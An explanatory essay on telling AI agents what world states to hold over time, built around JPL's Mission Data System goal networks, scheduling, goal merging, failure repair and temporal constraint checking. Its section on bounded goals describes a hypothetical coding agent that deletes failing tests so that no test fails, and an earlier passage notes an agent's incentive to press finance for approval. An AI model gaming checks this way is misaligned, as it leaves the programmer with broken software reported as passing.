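# Specifying intent to AI agents as temporal constraints on world state

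## Telling an agent the steps and telling it the state you want

An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out actions on a person's behalf, such as operating a spacecraft or editing files on a computer. The person can give the agent a list of actions to carry out in order. Or they can describe what conditions should hold in the world, and when, and let the agent choose the actions. Computer scientists call the first style procedural or imperative, and the second declarative. Spacecraft engineers worked out the declarative style in unusual detail because a distant spacecraft has to act for long stretches with nobody to consult.

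### One request, written twice

*Mission Planning and Execution Within the Mission Data System*, by Barrett, Knight and colleagues, describes planning software built at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). In one example, a spacecraft must send data to Earth for ten minutes, starting 6,000 seconds after an agreed reference time. Its transmitter works only when warm (between 10 and 20 °C). The plan allows between 100 and 900 seconds for an electric heater to warm it.

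As a command sequence, the spacecraft term for a step-by-step instruction, the request might read:

- At 5,100 seconds, switch the heater on.
- At 6,000 seconds, switch the transmitter on.
- At 6,600 seconds, switch both off.

As conditions on the world, with A, B and C standing for moments in time, it reads:

- From A to B, the temperature moves into the range 10–20 °C.
- From B to C, the temperature stays in that range.
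- From B to C, the transmitter is sending data.
- B falls at 6,000 seconds, C falls 600 seconds after B, and A falls between 100 and 900 seconds before B.

The command list does not mention temperature. A reader who does not know the hardware cannot tell why the heater comes on fifteen minutes early, and a computer that only executes the list cannot detect that the warming failed. If it does fail, the computer will still switch on the cold transmitter at 6,000 seconds and finish on schedule. Somebody worked out the reasons for each command, but those reasons stay on the ground. Daniel Dvorak, a JPL engineer, complained in a 2008 abstract on JPL's *Publications* page that planners know the objectives and health limits but the spacecraft receives only the commands.

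The second version instead leaves out the heater, so software has to work out that warming the transmitter means running the heater, a process called elaboration. The conditions also don't cover anything after C. In the JPL system, the heater, temperature and transmitter then become "unconstrained", and the controller for each does whatever its engineers judged prudent, which for the transmitter means staying off. So the people who wrote the models and controllers, rather than the person making the request, determine the method and what happens after C.

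### State variables, goals and networks

A *state variable* is a quantity describing one aspect of the world that can change over time. In the running case, the transmitter is either off or sending, the temperature is a number of degrees, and the heater is on, off, stuck on or stuck off. Barrett and colleagues also mention more complex state variables, such as the orientation of a rover and the list of files, with their sizes, in a memory unit. They also record which variables affect which. For example, the heater affects the temperature, which affects the transmitter. A description of how states change and affect one another is a *world model*.

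A *state goal* is a constraint on the value of a state variable over a time interval with a defined start and end, such as "the transmitter is sending from B to C". The start or end of a goal's interval is a *timepoint*. Its exact time may stay open within limits. For example, timepoint A can fall anywhere from 5,100 to 5,900 seconds. A *goal network* is a set of state goals whose timepoints are linked by limits on the time between them. The four lines above describe a small goal network.

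A *maintenance goal* is a state goal that requires a condition to hold throughout an interval, such as keeping the temperature at 10–20 °C from B to C, rather than just to be reached once. Many everyday requests require both reaching a condition and maintaining one. *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming* (Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff, 2011) gives the example of a software assistant that books a meeting. The person presumably wants the assistant to put the meeting in everyone's calendar and then, because calendars change, to keep the participants available until it takes place.

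Dastani and colleagues also note an ambiguity in the word "maintain". A proactive agent foresees that a condition is about to fail and prevents the failure, while a reactive agent restores the condition after it fails. The difference hardly matters for a room thermostat, but with a transmitter that fails when cold, the data has already been interrupted by the time a reactive agent responds.

### Reach, keep and "by a deadline" in symbols

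*Temporal logic* is a formal language for statements about time. A formula in it is true or false of a sequence of states, which one can picture as a series of snapshots of the world. Write W for "the temperature is between 10 and 20 °C" and S for "the transmitter is sending". The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Three further symbols carry the time:

- ◇W, "eventually W", is true if W holds in the present snapshot or in some later one. This is *reach*.
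- □W, "always W", is true if W holds in the present snapshot and in every later one. This is *keep*.
- ¬S U W, "not S until W", is true if W holds in some snapshot, now or later, and S is false in every snapshot before it.

None of these involves a clock. An agent that warms the transmitter next year satisfies ◇W. A deadline needs an interval attached to the symbol, so that ◇[0, 6000] W means that W holds at some moment in the first 6,000 seconds. The whole of the operator's request then fits in one formula:

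□[6000, 6600] (W ∧ S)

At every moment from 6,000 to 6,600 seconds, the transmitter is warm and sending. This formula already implies the deadline, since a temperature in range at 6,000 seconds must have reached that range by then. The separate warming goal in the network therefore adds no requirement on the world. The network includes it because the JPL scheduler rejects a plan in which the temperature goes from "anything" to "in range" with no time for the change.

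Planning languages have ready-made phrases for common patterns. Planning.wiki, a reference site for these languages, lists "hold-during", which requires a condition to hold between two given times, and "always-within", which requires that whenever one condition arises, another follows within a set time.

An exact formula can require more than its writer intended. Dastani and colleagues write the rule that their assistant must not book travel before the budget is approved as ¬bookTravel U budgetApproved. By the definition above, that formula is true only if someone eventually approves the budget. If the finance department never does, an agent that correctly booked nothing has still failed its goal, and an agent with any influence over finance has a reason to press for approval. Logicians also have a weaker "until", which would make the formula true if the budget is never approved and the agent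 never books travel. This is closer to what most people would mean by the rule.

### Four requests that sound alike

People often use "goal" or "constraint" for any of the following.

| What the request restricts | In the transmitter case | When the agent has met it |
|---|---|---|
| A state over an interval (state goal) | The temperature stays at 10–20 °C from 6,000 to 6,600 seconds | The condition held at every moment of the interval |
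| Which actions occur, and in what order (action constraint) | The heater command comes before the transmitter command | The log of actions shows the permitted order |
| The final state, with no interval | The data are on the ground | The condition holds when the agent stops |
| Nothing; it names a quantity to maximise | Send as much data as possible | Never conclusively, since more is always better |

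An agent can obey an action constraint without reaching the state the constraint was meant to ensure. Suppose a rule requires the agent to issue the heater command before the transmitter command. If the heater is stuck off, the agent can comply while the transmitter is still cold. If sunlight has already warmed the transmitter, the rule still forbids transmission until the agent issues an unnecessary heater command. Words like "always" and "before" don't show whether a rule is a state goal or an action constraint, because they can apply to either. Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala (2023), in *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL*, added constraints on a plan's actions to a standard planning language and kept the temporal operators it already used for constraints on states. A practical test is whether a breach would show up in snapshots of the world, as for a state goal,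 or in a record of what the agent did, as for an action constraint. Some requests concern the action itself. A person who says "do not email the client without asking me" cares about whether the agent sends the email, whatever state the client's inbox ends up in.

A final-state goal does not constrain how the agent reaches that state. The agent may drain the battery or overwrite other files on the way, and it need not keep the condition true after it stops. A goal to maximise a quantity, unlike all the others, has no point at which it is complete. An eleventh minute of transmission adds nothing to a ten-minute state goal, but an agent told to send as much as possible scores higher for each extra minute and for every watt it can divert from other equipment.

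### Bounded goals, and two ways they go wrong

State goals like the one in the running case are *bounded*, meaning that they have limits on value, time and scope. The limit on value is the range 10–20 °C, so hotter is not better and 25 °C is a failure. The limit on time is the interval, after which the agent's duty ends. Some maintenance goals have no such end. For example, the notation of Dastani and colleagues includes a goal to maintain a condition "until" something that is never true, which means forever. The limit on scope is the choice of state variable, which here is the transmitter's temperature and no other part of the spacecraft.

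Scope is the weakest of these limits because it restricts what the agent must control but not what it may disturb. A *side effect* is a change to the world that the task did not require and the person would not have wanted. An agent that runs the heater for hours beforehand as a precaution meets every temperature goal but may drain the battery that the next observation needs. Barrett and colleagues use the term more widely, for any effect on a variable outside the chain that leads to the request. In their example, which concerns electrical power, the heater uses 10 watts and transmission uses 25. Spare power is 30 watts during warm-up and 5 watts during transmission, and the required minimum is 4. A planner can account for that minimum only because an engineer added spare power to the model and set a goal on it.

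*Specification gaming* is meeting a stated objective literally while defeating its purpose. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent for a state in which none of a program's automated tests fail, and the agent deletes the failing tests. The condition now holds, but the program is as broken as before. Tighter limits on value or time would not have helped, because the programmer wanted working software but specified only that no tests fail.

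### Where the idea came from

Early work on automated planning treated a goal as a set of acceptable final states, and any plan that ended in one of them was correct. In *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals* (1996), Fahiem Bacchus and Froduald Kabanza defined a goal as a set of acceptable *sequences* of states, so a plan is correct if carrying it out produces one of those sequences. They wrote these goals in a temporal logic with time intervals attached to its operators, which let them express deadlines, conditions to maintain and conditions to avoid throughout. A final-state goal is a special case that constrains only the end of the sequence. Constraints on the states a plan passes through were later added to PDDL, the planning language that Bonassi and colleagues extended.

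JPL reached a similar form from control engineering. According to JPL's *Mission Data System* page, the project was set up in 1998 because the engineers who specified a spacecraft's behaviour and those who programmed it often misunderstood each other, and because operating methods were awkward and error-prone. *An Ontology for State Analysis* (Wagner, Rouquette and colleagues, 2012) describes the resulting design method, which replaces open-loop commands, issued without checking their effect, with constraints on state variables over a time interval.

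JPL engineers promoted a definition of *goal-based operation* that appears in *Toward a Standard for Goal-Based Operations*, the slides of a working group that Dvorak chaired at GSAW, a conference on spacecraft ground systems, in 2006. It defines a goal as an explicit expression of what the operator or customer intends. The operator should "specify what you want to happen, not how to accomplish it", in a form that someone can verify. The spacecraft then receives the goal and chooses among the available ways to meet it. The definition also counts flight rules and other operating limits as part of intent, so a safety limit and a task are the same kind of object, and one piece of software can check them against each other.

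### The case for each style

A step list's main attraction is that a reviewer can read it and know what the agent will do. It lists every command and its time, and engineers can rehearse the exact sequence on a simulator before they send it. With a goal network, the commands depend on choices that software makes later, so the reviewer has to trust the models and the planner as well as the request. Supporters of goals acknowledged this. In *Goal-based Operations*, a talk to the same working group, Ingham (2006) listed among the open questions how to assure the reliability of goal-based tools and how to win over managers whose attitude to software was "If it hasn't flown before, I don't want to fly it".

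GSAW described goals as more readable and verifiable than command sequences. This claim came from advocates and was not based on measurement, but it conflicts less than it seems to with the view that step lists are more readable. A step list makes it easy to predict what the agent will do but hard to judge whether doing it serves the purpose, and a goal network roughly reverses this.

The argument for goals is strongest when the world departs from the plan. Barrett and colleagues point out that nobody can predict exactly how much time and energy a Mars rover's drive will take, because nobody can tell how loose the ground is before the rover drives over it. In the transmitter case, suppose the heater switches itself off at 5,400 seconds. An agent working through the command list sends nothing useful and reports no error, since it issued every command on time. The JPL software compares the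 heater's state with its goal, so it detects the failure, moves timepoint A to after 5,400 seconds and tries the heater again, and the transmission can still start on schedule.

A careful engineer writing commands could have added a line that checks the heater and retries. Goals are more useful for faults that nobody wrote a line for, but even there they have limits. If the heater fails at 5,910 seconds, less than the minimum 100 seconds remains for warming, and the network includes no other way to transmit. The software must drop the request or put the vehicle into a protective safe mode. Barrett and colleagues show that it could instead send at a low data rate without heating if an engineer had supplied that option beforehand.

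## How a network of state goals is built, merged and carried out

The planner in JPL's Mission Data System starts with a goal from the operator, such as ten minutes of transmission beginning at 6,000 seconds. Barrett and colleagues describe how the planner copies the goal network that the spacecraft is carrying out, then adds the new goal and any supporting goals it needs to the copy. It then fits the added goals onto timelines alongside the existing ones. If everything fits, the copy replaces the network in use. Otherwise, the planner discards the copy and the spacecraft continues as before.

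The planner works on a copy of the network, so the spacecraft can keep acting while the planner computes. The copy could be out of date by the time it is ready to be swapped in. The planner therefore may not place a new timepoint before any timepoint that has already occurred, including those that occurred after it made the copy. As a result, the swap never changes the constraints in force at that moment.

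### Adding the supporting goals

Elaboration relies on rules called tactics, which engineers write in advance. The transmitter case uses three:

- To transmit data, first move the temperature into the range 10–20 °C, which takes 100 to 900 seconds, and then keep it there for as long as the transmission lasts.
- To move the temperature into a range, have the heater on during the move.
- To keep the temperature in a range, have the heater on throughout.

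Given the operator's goal, the transmission tactic requests two temperature goals, and each of those leads to a heater goal, making five goals in total. Elaboration also creates timepoint A, the start of the warm-up, which the operator never mentioned. Timepoints B and C, the start and end of the transmission, came with the operator's request.

Older planners do something similar when they add actions to set up the conditions for other actions. An action usually finishes before the action it prepares for begins, but a supporting goal often has to hold at the same time as the goal it supports. For example, the transmitter has to be warm throughout the transmission, not only at the start.

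Each goal has its own small program, called an elaborator, which picks a tactic, starts elaborators for the supporting goals and waits for them to report success. The elaborators keep running while the spacecraft carries out the network, so they can choose a different tactic if something goes wrong.

Engineers derive the tactics from a model of the hardware. JPL's *State Analysis*, a page on the design method behind the system, lists questions they must answer about every state variable, such as whether a command can change it directly or only through other variables, and which sub-goals might support a goal on it. No command sets the transmitter's temperature directly, so any goal on the temperature has to work through the heater.

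As written, the tactics add both heater goals to the network even if sunlight has already warmed the transmitter to 15 °C. An engineer would have to supply another tactic to handle that case differently.

### Fitting the goals onto timelines

After elaboration, the scheduler takes one state variable at a time and places its goals on a timeline, one by one. The temperature's timeline starts as one stretch marked "unconstrained". The scheduler cuts this stretch at A and B and places the warm-up goal between them, then cuts it at C and places the goal of staying warm from B to C. The heater and the transmitter also have timelines, and all three timelines share the same timepoints.

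The scheduler then runs a propagation test, which checks whether each stretch of a timeline can follow the one before it. A timeline that goes from "unconstrained" to "warming" to "warm" passes, but one that goes directly from "unconstrained" to "warm" fails.

The planner chooses which tactic to use for each goal and where to put each goal's start and end relative to other timepoints. A choice fails if the tactic does not apply, two goals on one timeline are incompatible, or the propagation test fails. The planner then *backtracks*, meaning that it returns to the most recent choice with an untried option, undoes everything after it and tries that option.

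Suppose engineers have supplied the unheated, low-data-rate option as a second tactic, and another request already holds the temperature at 0–5 °C for the whole period. The planner tries the heated tactic first. The scheduler cannot combine 10–20 °C with 0–5 °C, and it cannot move the goals to another time because the transmission must start at 6,000 seconds. The planner therefore backtracks into elaboration, removes the temperature and heater goals, and chooses the low-data-rate tactic. The scheduler can merge this tactic's goals into the network because none of them constrains the temperature.

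Barrett and colleagues call their search the simplest and least informed approach, and they built the planner from replaceable parts so that others could substitute a better search. Theirs always revisits the latest choice first, so if an early choice caused the problem, the planner may try many combinations of later choices before it reaches the early one.

### Merging goals on the same variable

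Two requests often concern the same variable at the same time, so the planner merges them into one constraint that satisfies both. For ranges, the merged constraint is the intersection, so [a, b] and [c, d] become [max(a, c), min(b, d)]. If the lower limit exceeds the upper one, no value satisfies both requests and the merge fails.

| Already on the timeline | New goal | Merged constraint |
|---|---|---|
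| Unconstrained | 10–20 °C | 10–20 °C |
| 0–50 °C | 10–20 °C | 10–20 °C |
| 15–30 °C | 10–20 °C | 15–20 °C |
| 0–5 °C | 10–20 °C | None, so the planner backtracks |

Merging applies only where the goals overlap in time. If a limit of 0–50 °C covers the whole plan, the transmitter must stay within 10–20 °C from B to C and within 0–50 °C the rest of the time. If the limit of 0–5 °C ended well before the warm-up began, it would not conflict with the transmission.

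The software keeps the original goals after merging them. The controller, the program that acts on a variable, receives only the merged constraint. Separate monitors continue to check each original goal, so the software can trace a failure to a particular request.

Intersection also works for variables that are not numbers. Any state goal defines a set of acceptable values, and merging two goals means finding the values in both sets. If one goal requires a certain file to be in memory and another requires a second file, the merged goal requires both files. The software has no general method for finding this overlap, so programmers write a merging function in C++ for each type of variable.

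Merging works for conditions that one state of the world can satisfy for everyone, but not for amounts that add up. If two devices each draw power, the planner has to add their demands together as effects on a separate power variable. Merging can also combine requests that should stay separate. If two scientists each request "the transmitter is sending" for the same ten minutes, a single transmission satisfies both goals, even if each scientist wanted ten minutes for their own data. To prevent this, the goals would have to specify which data to send.

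### Whether planners built on actions merge less easily

According to Barrett and colleagues, planners that represent a plan as a set of actions have trouble merging goals in this way. Their comparison covers five other systems, including Remote Agent, an experiment on a NASA probe. They based their argument on how each system represents a plan and did not test the systems against each other.

This reasoning is plausible because, in an action-based plan, "warm to 10–20 °C" and "warm to 15–30 °C" are separate actions, each with a start, an end and effects. To combine them, a planner has to detect that one warming could serve both purposes, adjust its target, delete the other action and check that no later step relied on the deleted one. With state goals, the planner compares the four endpoints of the two temperature ranges to see whether they overlap.

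Developers of belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents write a library of plans, which are recipes made of actions and subgoals, and an agent follows several plans at once. *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, by Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues, explains that BDI platforms typically treated a goal as only an event that triggers a plan. The software kept no record of what the goal was meant to achieve, so it could not check whether the goal had been met, had become impossible or interfered with another goal. Winikoff's later paper, *A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Goal Interactions*, calls such platforms "surprisingly naive" about how goals interact.

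Winikoff and colleagues proposed giving each goal a success condition and a failure condition. Goal(s, P, f) means "achieve s using the plans P, and give up if f becomes true". Their example is a hungry cat that plans to reach food on a table by way of a shelf. If the cat finds food on the shelf, the success condition "at food" is already true, and the cat drops the rest of its plan.

Recording these conditions also lets software look for shared subgoals. Driving to the beach and driving to the garage might both require buying petrol, so one stop could serve both trips. Their strict test requires a shared subgoal that appears whichever plans the agent chooses. They considered this too demanding and added a weaker test, which requires only that the agent can choose plans that share a subgoal. Under either test, the agent can find the overlap only because the goals are stated as conditions,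 which supports the case for declaring them.

Other researchers have merged plans without turning them into state constraints. *Intention Interleaving Via Classical Replanning* (Xu, McAreavey and colleagues) describes an earlier method by Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff that estimates each plan's definite and possible effects, and merges two plans only if the effects of one completely include those of the other. This rule is safe but misses partial overlaps. Suppose a Mars rover has one plan to connect to Earth, send soil results and disconnect, and another to connect, send images and disconnect. Neither plan's effects include all of the other's, so the rover would connect twice.

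Xu and colleagues merge single actions instead. Their method lists the points where different plans contain the same action and gives an ordinary planner a reward for each repeat it skips. The planner must keep every plan achievable. The rover then connects once, sends both sets of results and disconnects, which takes four actions rather than six.

The test used 63 simulated manufacturing cases, in which a robot drills holes in two to eight metal blocks and can skip a tool change when consecutive jobs use the same tool. Merging saved between 8% and 58% of the actions. With four blocks and three operations per block, two of them shared by all the blocks, it saved 12 of 36 actions. But these figures follow from the design of the cases. With n blocks, m operations per block and k shared operations, the possible saving is 2k(n − 1) out of 3mn actions, and the reported percentages match this formula.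 The test therefore shows that the planner found the available savings, but not how often real tasks have any. The cases were also neatly arranged, with shared operations in the same order in every block. In a naive implementation, the time needed to find the overlaps grows factorially.

Much earlier, Yang, Nau and Hendler (1992), in *Merging Separately Generated Plans with Restricted Interactions*, found that merging can stay efficient under restrictions looser than requiring the plans to be independent. So planners built on actions can merge plans, but they have to limit how the plans may interact, accept missed overlaps or do a lot of searching. This supports a modest version of the JPL claim, that merging is easier with state goals but also possible without them.

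The JPL planner has its own weakness in merging goals. If two requests both need the link to Earth, their "link is up" goals merge easily, but only if they overlap in time. The search accepts the first network that passes its tests and doesn't favor networks that move goals together. It could therefore schedule two separate connections where the planner used by Xu and colleagues would try to schedule a single shared one.

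State goals have a clearer advantage for standing limits. *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals* (2024) gives the example of travelling to a place without exceeding a gradient of 5%. The gradient limit restricts which plans the agent may choose and how it carries them out, but no plan achieves it. BDI researchers usually represent an agent's options as a tree of goals and the plans for achieving them, and it is unclear how to put such a limit into the tree. An older BDI system did accept limits of this kind, but developers had to write extra code to keep them true. The 2024 paper drops the tree to let agents pursue several such goals at once. In the JPL design, a gradient limit would be one more constraint on a timeline, merged with the others.

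### Carrying out the network

The five timepoints in the finished network are A, B, C, the reference time and the end of the planning period.

To carry out the network, the software *fires* each timepoint in turn. Firing a timepoint sets its time to the present moment. The software then sends the next constraint on each affected timeline to that variable's controller, stops monitoring the goals that end there and starts monitoring the goals that begin there. A timepoint fires as soon as the goals after it are ready to start, or when its time limit forces it to. The transmitter case runs like this:

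- At 5,100 seconds, an alarm wakes the software. The warm-up can start from any temperature and the heater is ready, so A fires and the heater comes on.
- At 6,000 seconds, a second alarm goes off. B has no leeway, so it fires and the transmitter starts sending.
- At 6,600 seconds, C fires. All three variables become unconstrained, and monitoring of the goals stops.

Between alarms, the software does no reasoning about timepoints at all, which saves computing time.

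A fires at the earliest moment allowed, so the heater runs for the full 900 seconds before transmission even if 100 would have been enough. Starting early leaves plenty of time to recover from a fault but uses more energy than starting late.

B fires at 6,000 seconds whatever the temperature is. If the transmitter has reached only 5 °C, the transmission goal still takes effect, and the monitor for the goal of staying at 10–20 °C detects the failure immediately. Checking the network beforehand shows only that the plan is possible if the hardware behaves as modeled.

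The monitors also depend on estimates of the state variables, which they compare with the goals. Each variable has an estimator, a program separate from the controller that works out the variable's value from measurements. If a broken thermometer reported 15 °C and the estimator accepted that reading, the software would treat the transmitter as warm.

Many systems describe each action twice, once for planning and once for execution, and the two descriptions can disagree. The JPL scheduler avoids this source of error by checking the same constraints that the controllers later receive.

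Giving every goal an end also makes maintenance goals easy to handle, because each one ends when its final timepoint fires. Some later designs lack this feature. In *Goal Lifecycle Networks for Robotics*, Roberts, Hiatt and colleagues built goal networks on state variables at the US Naval Research Laboratory. Their software counts a network as solved when no goals remain in it, so a maintenance goal would keep the network from ever being solved. They left that problem for future work.

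### Responding when a goal fails

Engineers write a monitor function for each goal, and the function can trigger any response they choose. Barrett and colleagues list six standard responses, roughly from mild to drastic:

1. Delay the failed goal and the goals that support it.
2. Delay the goal that the failed goal supports, moving further up the chain if necessary.
3. Find another way to meet the failed goal, and reschedule.
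4. Find another way to meet the goal that it supports, again moving up if necessary, and reschedule.
5. Remove the operator's request that led to the failed goal.
6. Remove all requests and put the spacecraft into a safe state.

A traditional spacecraft goes directly to the safe state. The milder responses let this spacecraft keep as much of the plan as it can. These responses also follow the planner's search in reverse. Delaying a goal revisits a scheduling choice, and finding another way to meet it revisits the choice of tactic. Removing a request has the same result as failing to schedule it.

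When the heater switches itself off at 5,400 seconds, the software makes its repair by moving timepoint A later. It first tries to delay only the "heater on" goal, but this fails because the heater must be on for the whole warm-up, so the two goals start together. It then moves up to the warm-up goal and delays both. This leaves nearly 600 seconds for warming, within the permitted 100 to 900.

If the heater switched itself off again, the same repair would be available until 5,900 seconds, the latest time at which A can fall. The failure at 5,910 seconds comes too late for that repair.

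The repair works because the network records why the heater is on and how much slack the warm-up has. But the repair relies on switching the heater on again, and the software does not diagnose what went wrong.

The responses may not be tried in the order listed. Barrett and colleagues write that the default starts with the third response, a new way to meet the failed goal, but their worked example tries delays first. Engineers can set the response for each goal, so both orders are possible, but an operator would need to know which one applies. Changing the method before trying a delay could lose the full data rate when a short delay would have been enough.

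Another limit is that the software can detect problems too late. The warm-up goal's monitor can detect in advance that the temperature will not reach its range in time, but it checks only its own goal. *Real-Time Projection to Verify Plan Success During Execution* reports that earlier versions of the system detected and responded to violations only when they occurred, and describes a later extension that keeps re-checking the whole plan as conditions change. With the extension, the system could detect from a slow start to one activity that a goal hours later is no longer achievable, while there is still time to change the plan.

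### Choosing between requests

Operators often ask a rover to visit more rocks or send more data in a week than it can. The JPL planner elaborates and schedules their requests in order of priority, fitting each one around those already in the network. The 2004 version dropped any request that did not fit.

The developers planned to keep such requests on a "pending" list instead. A request would also join the list if it failed during execution and the software removed it. The planner would retry the pending requests in priority order whenever another request failed or a monitor found that the spacecraft was using less time or power than expected. A request would leave the list when the planner scheduled it or its deadline passed.

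*Runtime Goal Selection with Oversubscribed Resources* (Rabideau and Chien, 2008) describes a simpler system, built at JPL, that does keep rejected goals. Every goal has a fixed start time and duration, so the software only has to decide which goals to accept. It considers them in order of priority, taking the earlier request first when priorities are equal, and accepts each goal that does not conflict with those already accepted. A goal that has already started stays accepted even if a higher-priority one arrives.

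Three goals, A, B and C, illustrate the rule. C has the highest priority, B the next highest and A the lowest. B overlaps with both C and A, but C and A do not overlap. The software accepts C and therefore rejects B. It then accepts A, even though A has a lower priority than B, because A overlaps only with B.

Keeping rejected goals is useful when plans change. In one scenario, a spacecraft orbiting Mars has a high-priority observation scheduled that leaves no time to relay data from a rover on the surface. If a fault cancels the observation, the relay becomes the best remaining goal and the software selects it. This case was studied on paper. The prototype ran on scenarios from an Earth-observing satellite, with a simple simulator in place of the spacecraft.

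Under the strict ranking, one high-priority goal can displace any number of lower-priority goals, even if scientists would rather have ten good observations than one slightly better one. Rabideau and Chien chose this ranking partly because the satellite's scientists were most comfortable with it. They also chose not to search for other times or methods, because spacecraft engineers tend to prefer consistent and predictable behaviour. The Mission Data System does search for them, which gives a lower-priority request more chances to fit but makes it harder for operators to predict which requests will succeed and when.

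### Behaviours that involve several variables

Separate timelines work well for the transmitter because its parts need little coordination. The heater has to be on and the temperature in range during the right intervals, and events have to happen in the right order. Driving across Mars while avoiding hazards is harder because the cameras have to photograph the ground ahead of the wheels, and the wheels have to respond to hazards in those images. Goals on two timelines can require the cameras to take pictures while the wheels turn, but they don't describe this continuous exchange.

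Barrett and colleagues raise the objection themselves and answer that controllers can delegate. A controller normally receives constraints only from the planner, but with delegation it can also accept them directly from other controllers. For example, the planner might give a single goal to the controller that manages the drive, and that controller would then direct the cameras and wheels from moment to moment. Their paper omits the details.

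Delegation makes such behaviours possible but moves the coordination out of the goal network and into a controller's code. The planner can only merge and check goals that appear on its timelines. If the driving controller uses a camera without a matching goal on the camera's timeline, the planner could accept another request to point that camera somewhere else during the drive. To prevent this, an engineer would have to add a tactic that reserves the camera whenever the rover drives. The operator would also see less, since the network would show where the rover should go but not how the cameras and wheels work together to get it there safely.

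## How conflicts and impossible goals are detected

A planner that works with declared goals can sometimes prove, before the agent acts, that no behaviour will meet them. The easiest case involves only timing. A computer can determine, quickly and in every case, whether the timepoints can be assigned times that respect all the limits between them. The problem gets harder when some of the timing depends on nature, or when the agent has to respond to other people's choices.

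### Checking the times

Dechter, Meiri and Pearl (1991), in *Temporal constraint networks*, set out what became the standard method. In a *simple temporal network*, every limit has the form t_j − t_i ≤ w, meaning that timepoint j comes at most w seconds after timepoint i. A negative w sets a minimum. If A must come at least 100 seconds before B, then t_A − t_B ≤ −100. With e for the reference time, the transmitter network becomes:

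- t_B − t_e ≤ 6,000 and t_e − t_B ≤ −6,000, so transmission starts at exactly 6,000 seconds.
- t_B − t_A ≤ 900 and t_A − t_B ≤ −100, so the warm-up lasts 100 to 900 seconds.
- t_C − t_B ≤ 600 and t_B − t_C ≤ −600, so transmission lasts exactly 600 seconds.

The *distance graph* has a dot for each timepoint and an arrow from i to j, labeled w, for each inequality. The sum of the labels along a path limits the time between its ends. The path from e to B to A gives 6,000 − 100 = 5,900, so A can come no later than 5,900 seconds. The path from A to B to e gives 900 − 6,000 = −5,100, so A can come no earlier than 5,100 seconds.

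If a path returns to its starting point, the timepoints cancel out of the sum and leave 0 ≤ total. A negative total makes this false, so no schedule exists. The converse also holds, so a network is *consistent*, meaning that at least one schedule satisfies it, exactly when its distance graph has no negative cycle. If there is no negative cycle, going around a cycle never shortens a path, so every timepoint has a shortest distance from e. These distances form a schedule that satisfies every limit, because for any arrow from i to j with label w, the shortest distance to j is at most the shortest distance to i plus w.

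Standard shortest-path algorithms do this in time at most cubic in the number of timepoints. Dechter and colleagues also proved that in a consistent network an agent can fix the timepoints one at a time, in any order, without having to undo a choice, as long as each time respects the shortest-path limits to those already fixed. A planner can therefore leave times open until the agent acts.

The check takes longer when a plan includes alternatives. "Temporal Constraint Networks" gives an example in which John travels to work by car (30–40 minutes) or by bus (at least 60), and Fred by car (20–30 minutes) or in a carpool (40–50). John left home between 7:10 and 7:20, Fred arrived at work between 8:00 and 8:10, and John arrived 10 to 20 minutes after Fred left home. If John took the bus, he arrived at 8:10 at the earliest, so Fred left home no earlier than 7:50. If Fred then took the carpool,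 he arrived no earlier than 8:30, which contradicts his arrival by 8:10. The other three combinations are possible. Each combination is a separate simple temporal network, so ten two-way choices can require 1,024 checks. The number of combinations grows in the same way when a planner has several tactics for each goal.

### The heater failure at 5,910 seconds

When the heater fails at 5,910 seconds, the JPL software has no way to save the transmission, and the distance graph shows why. A new warm-up cannot start before the failure, so t_e − t_A ≤ −5,910. This adds an arrow from A to e and completes a cycle from e to B to A and back:

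6,000 − 100 − 5,910 = −10

The plan is ten seconds short. For a failure at 5,400 seconds, the same cycle sums to +500, the slack that made the earlier repair possible.

The software described by Barrett and colleagues reaches this conclusion only after six repairs have failed. It tries to delay the heater, warm-up and transmission goals, and to find another tactic for each. The sum is more informative than the list of failures because it helps people see what could be changed. The operator could move the 6,000 and the engineers could reconsider the 100, but nobody can change the 5,910.

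The network is infeasible only in the model. By 5,910 seconds the heater had been running for 810 seconds, so the transmitter may well have been warm, but the tactic still requires another 100 seconds. Adding a tactic for restarting the heater on a warm transmitter would remove the conflict without changing the hardware or the request.

Barrett and colleagues distinguish temporal consistency, which requires at least one schedule to fit the time limits, from state consistency, which requires every schedule within those limits to satisfy the model of how the variables interact. Suppose a camera that draws 3 watts may run at any time between 5,000 and 7,000 seconds. During transmission, only 5 watts are spare and at least 4 must remain spare, so the camera must not run then. Some permitted schedules avoid the overlap but others do not, so the network fails the test for state consistency. The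 planner has to add a limit that places the camera's interval before or after transmission.

### When nature chooses the duration

A simple temporal network treats every duration as the agent's choice. Vidal and Fargier (1997), in *Contingent durations in temporal CSPs*, pointed out that outside events determine some durations, and proposed replacing consistency with *controllability*. A network is controllable if the agent can satisfy every limit whatever those durations turn out to be.

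*Study of the Computational Complexity of the Repair Problem* (Maris, Sumic and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a plan that is consistent but not controllable. One machine takes 5 to 12 minutes to make some components, a worker takes 5 to 15 minutes to check them, and a second machine takes 10 to 15 minutes to finish the product. The whole process must last between 25 and 30 minutes. The plan is consistent because some durations fit, such as 10, 8 and 10 minutes. But the worker controls only how long the check takes. If the machines take 12 and 15 minutes, even the fastest check brings the total to 32 minutes, which is over the limit, so the plan is not controllable.

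In this example, the manager can speed up the machines, but this lowers quality somewhat. If the machines take at most 11 and 14 minutes, the slowest case takes 11 + 5 + 14 = 30 minutes. The second machine can then start at minute 16 every day, and the process always finishes on time.

The guarantees the agent can make also depend on when it learns the durations. Researchers distinguish three levels of controllability, illustrated here with a transmitter that takes 100 to 900 seconds to warm up.

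| Level | What the agent needs to know | A request that meets this level but no stricter one |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Nothing, since one fixed timetable always works | Start transmitting at 6,000 seconds with the transmitter warm |
| Dynamic | Each duration once it has ended | Start transmitting within 60 seconds of the transmitter becoming warm |
| Weak | Every duration before starting | Start transmitting at 6,000 seconds, with the transmitter having become warm less than 60 seconds earlier |

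In the strong case, the agent switches the heater on at 5,100 seconds and keeps it on. In the dynamic case, it watches the thermometer. In the weak case, it would have to know in advance how long the warm-up will take, which it usually does not.

The repair at 5,400 seconds looks less secure by this standard. The network is consistent because nearly 600 seconds remain for the warm-up, but consistency shows only that the repaired plan could work. If 900 seconds is how long warming can take, rather than how long the planner chooses to allow, the transmitter may still be cold at 6,000 seconds.

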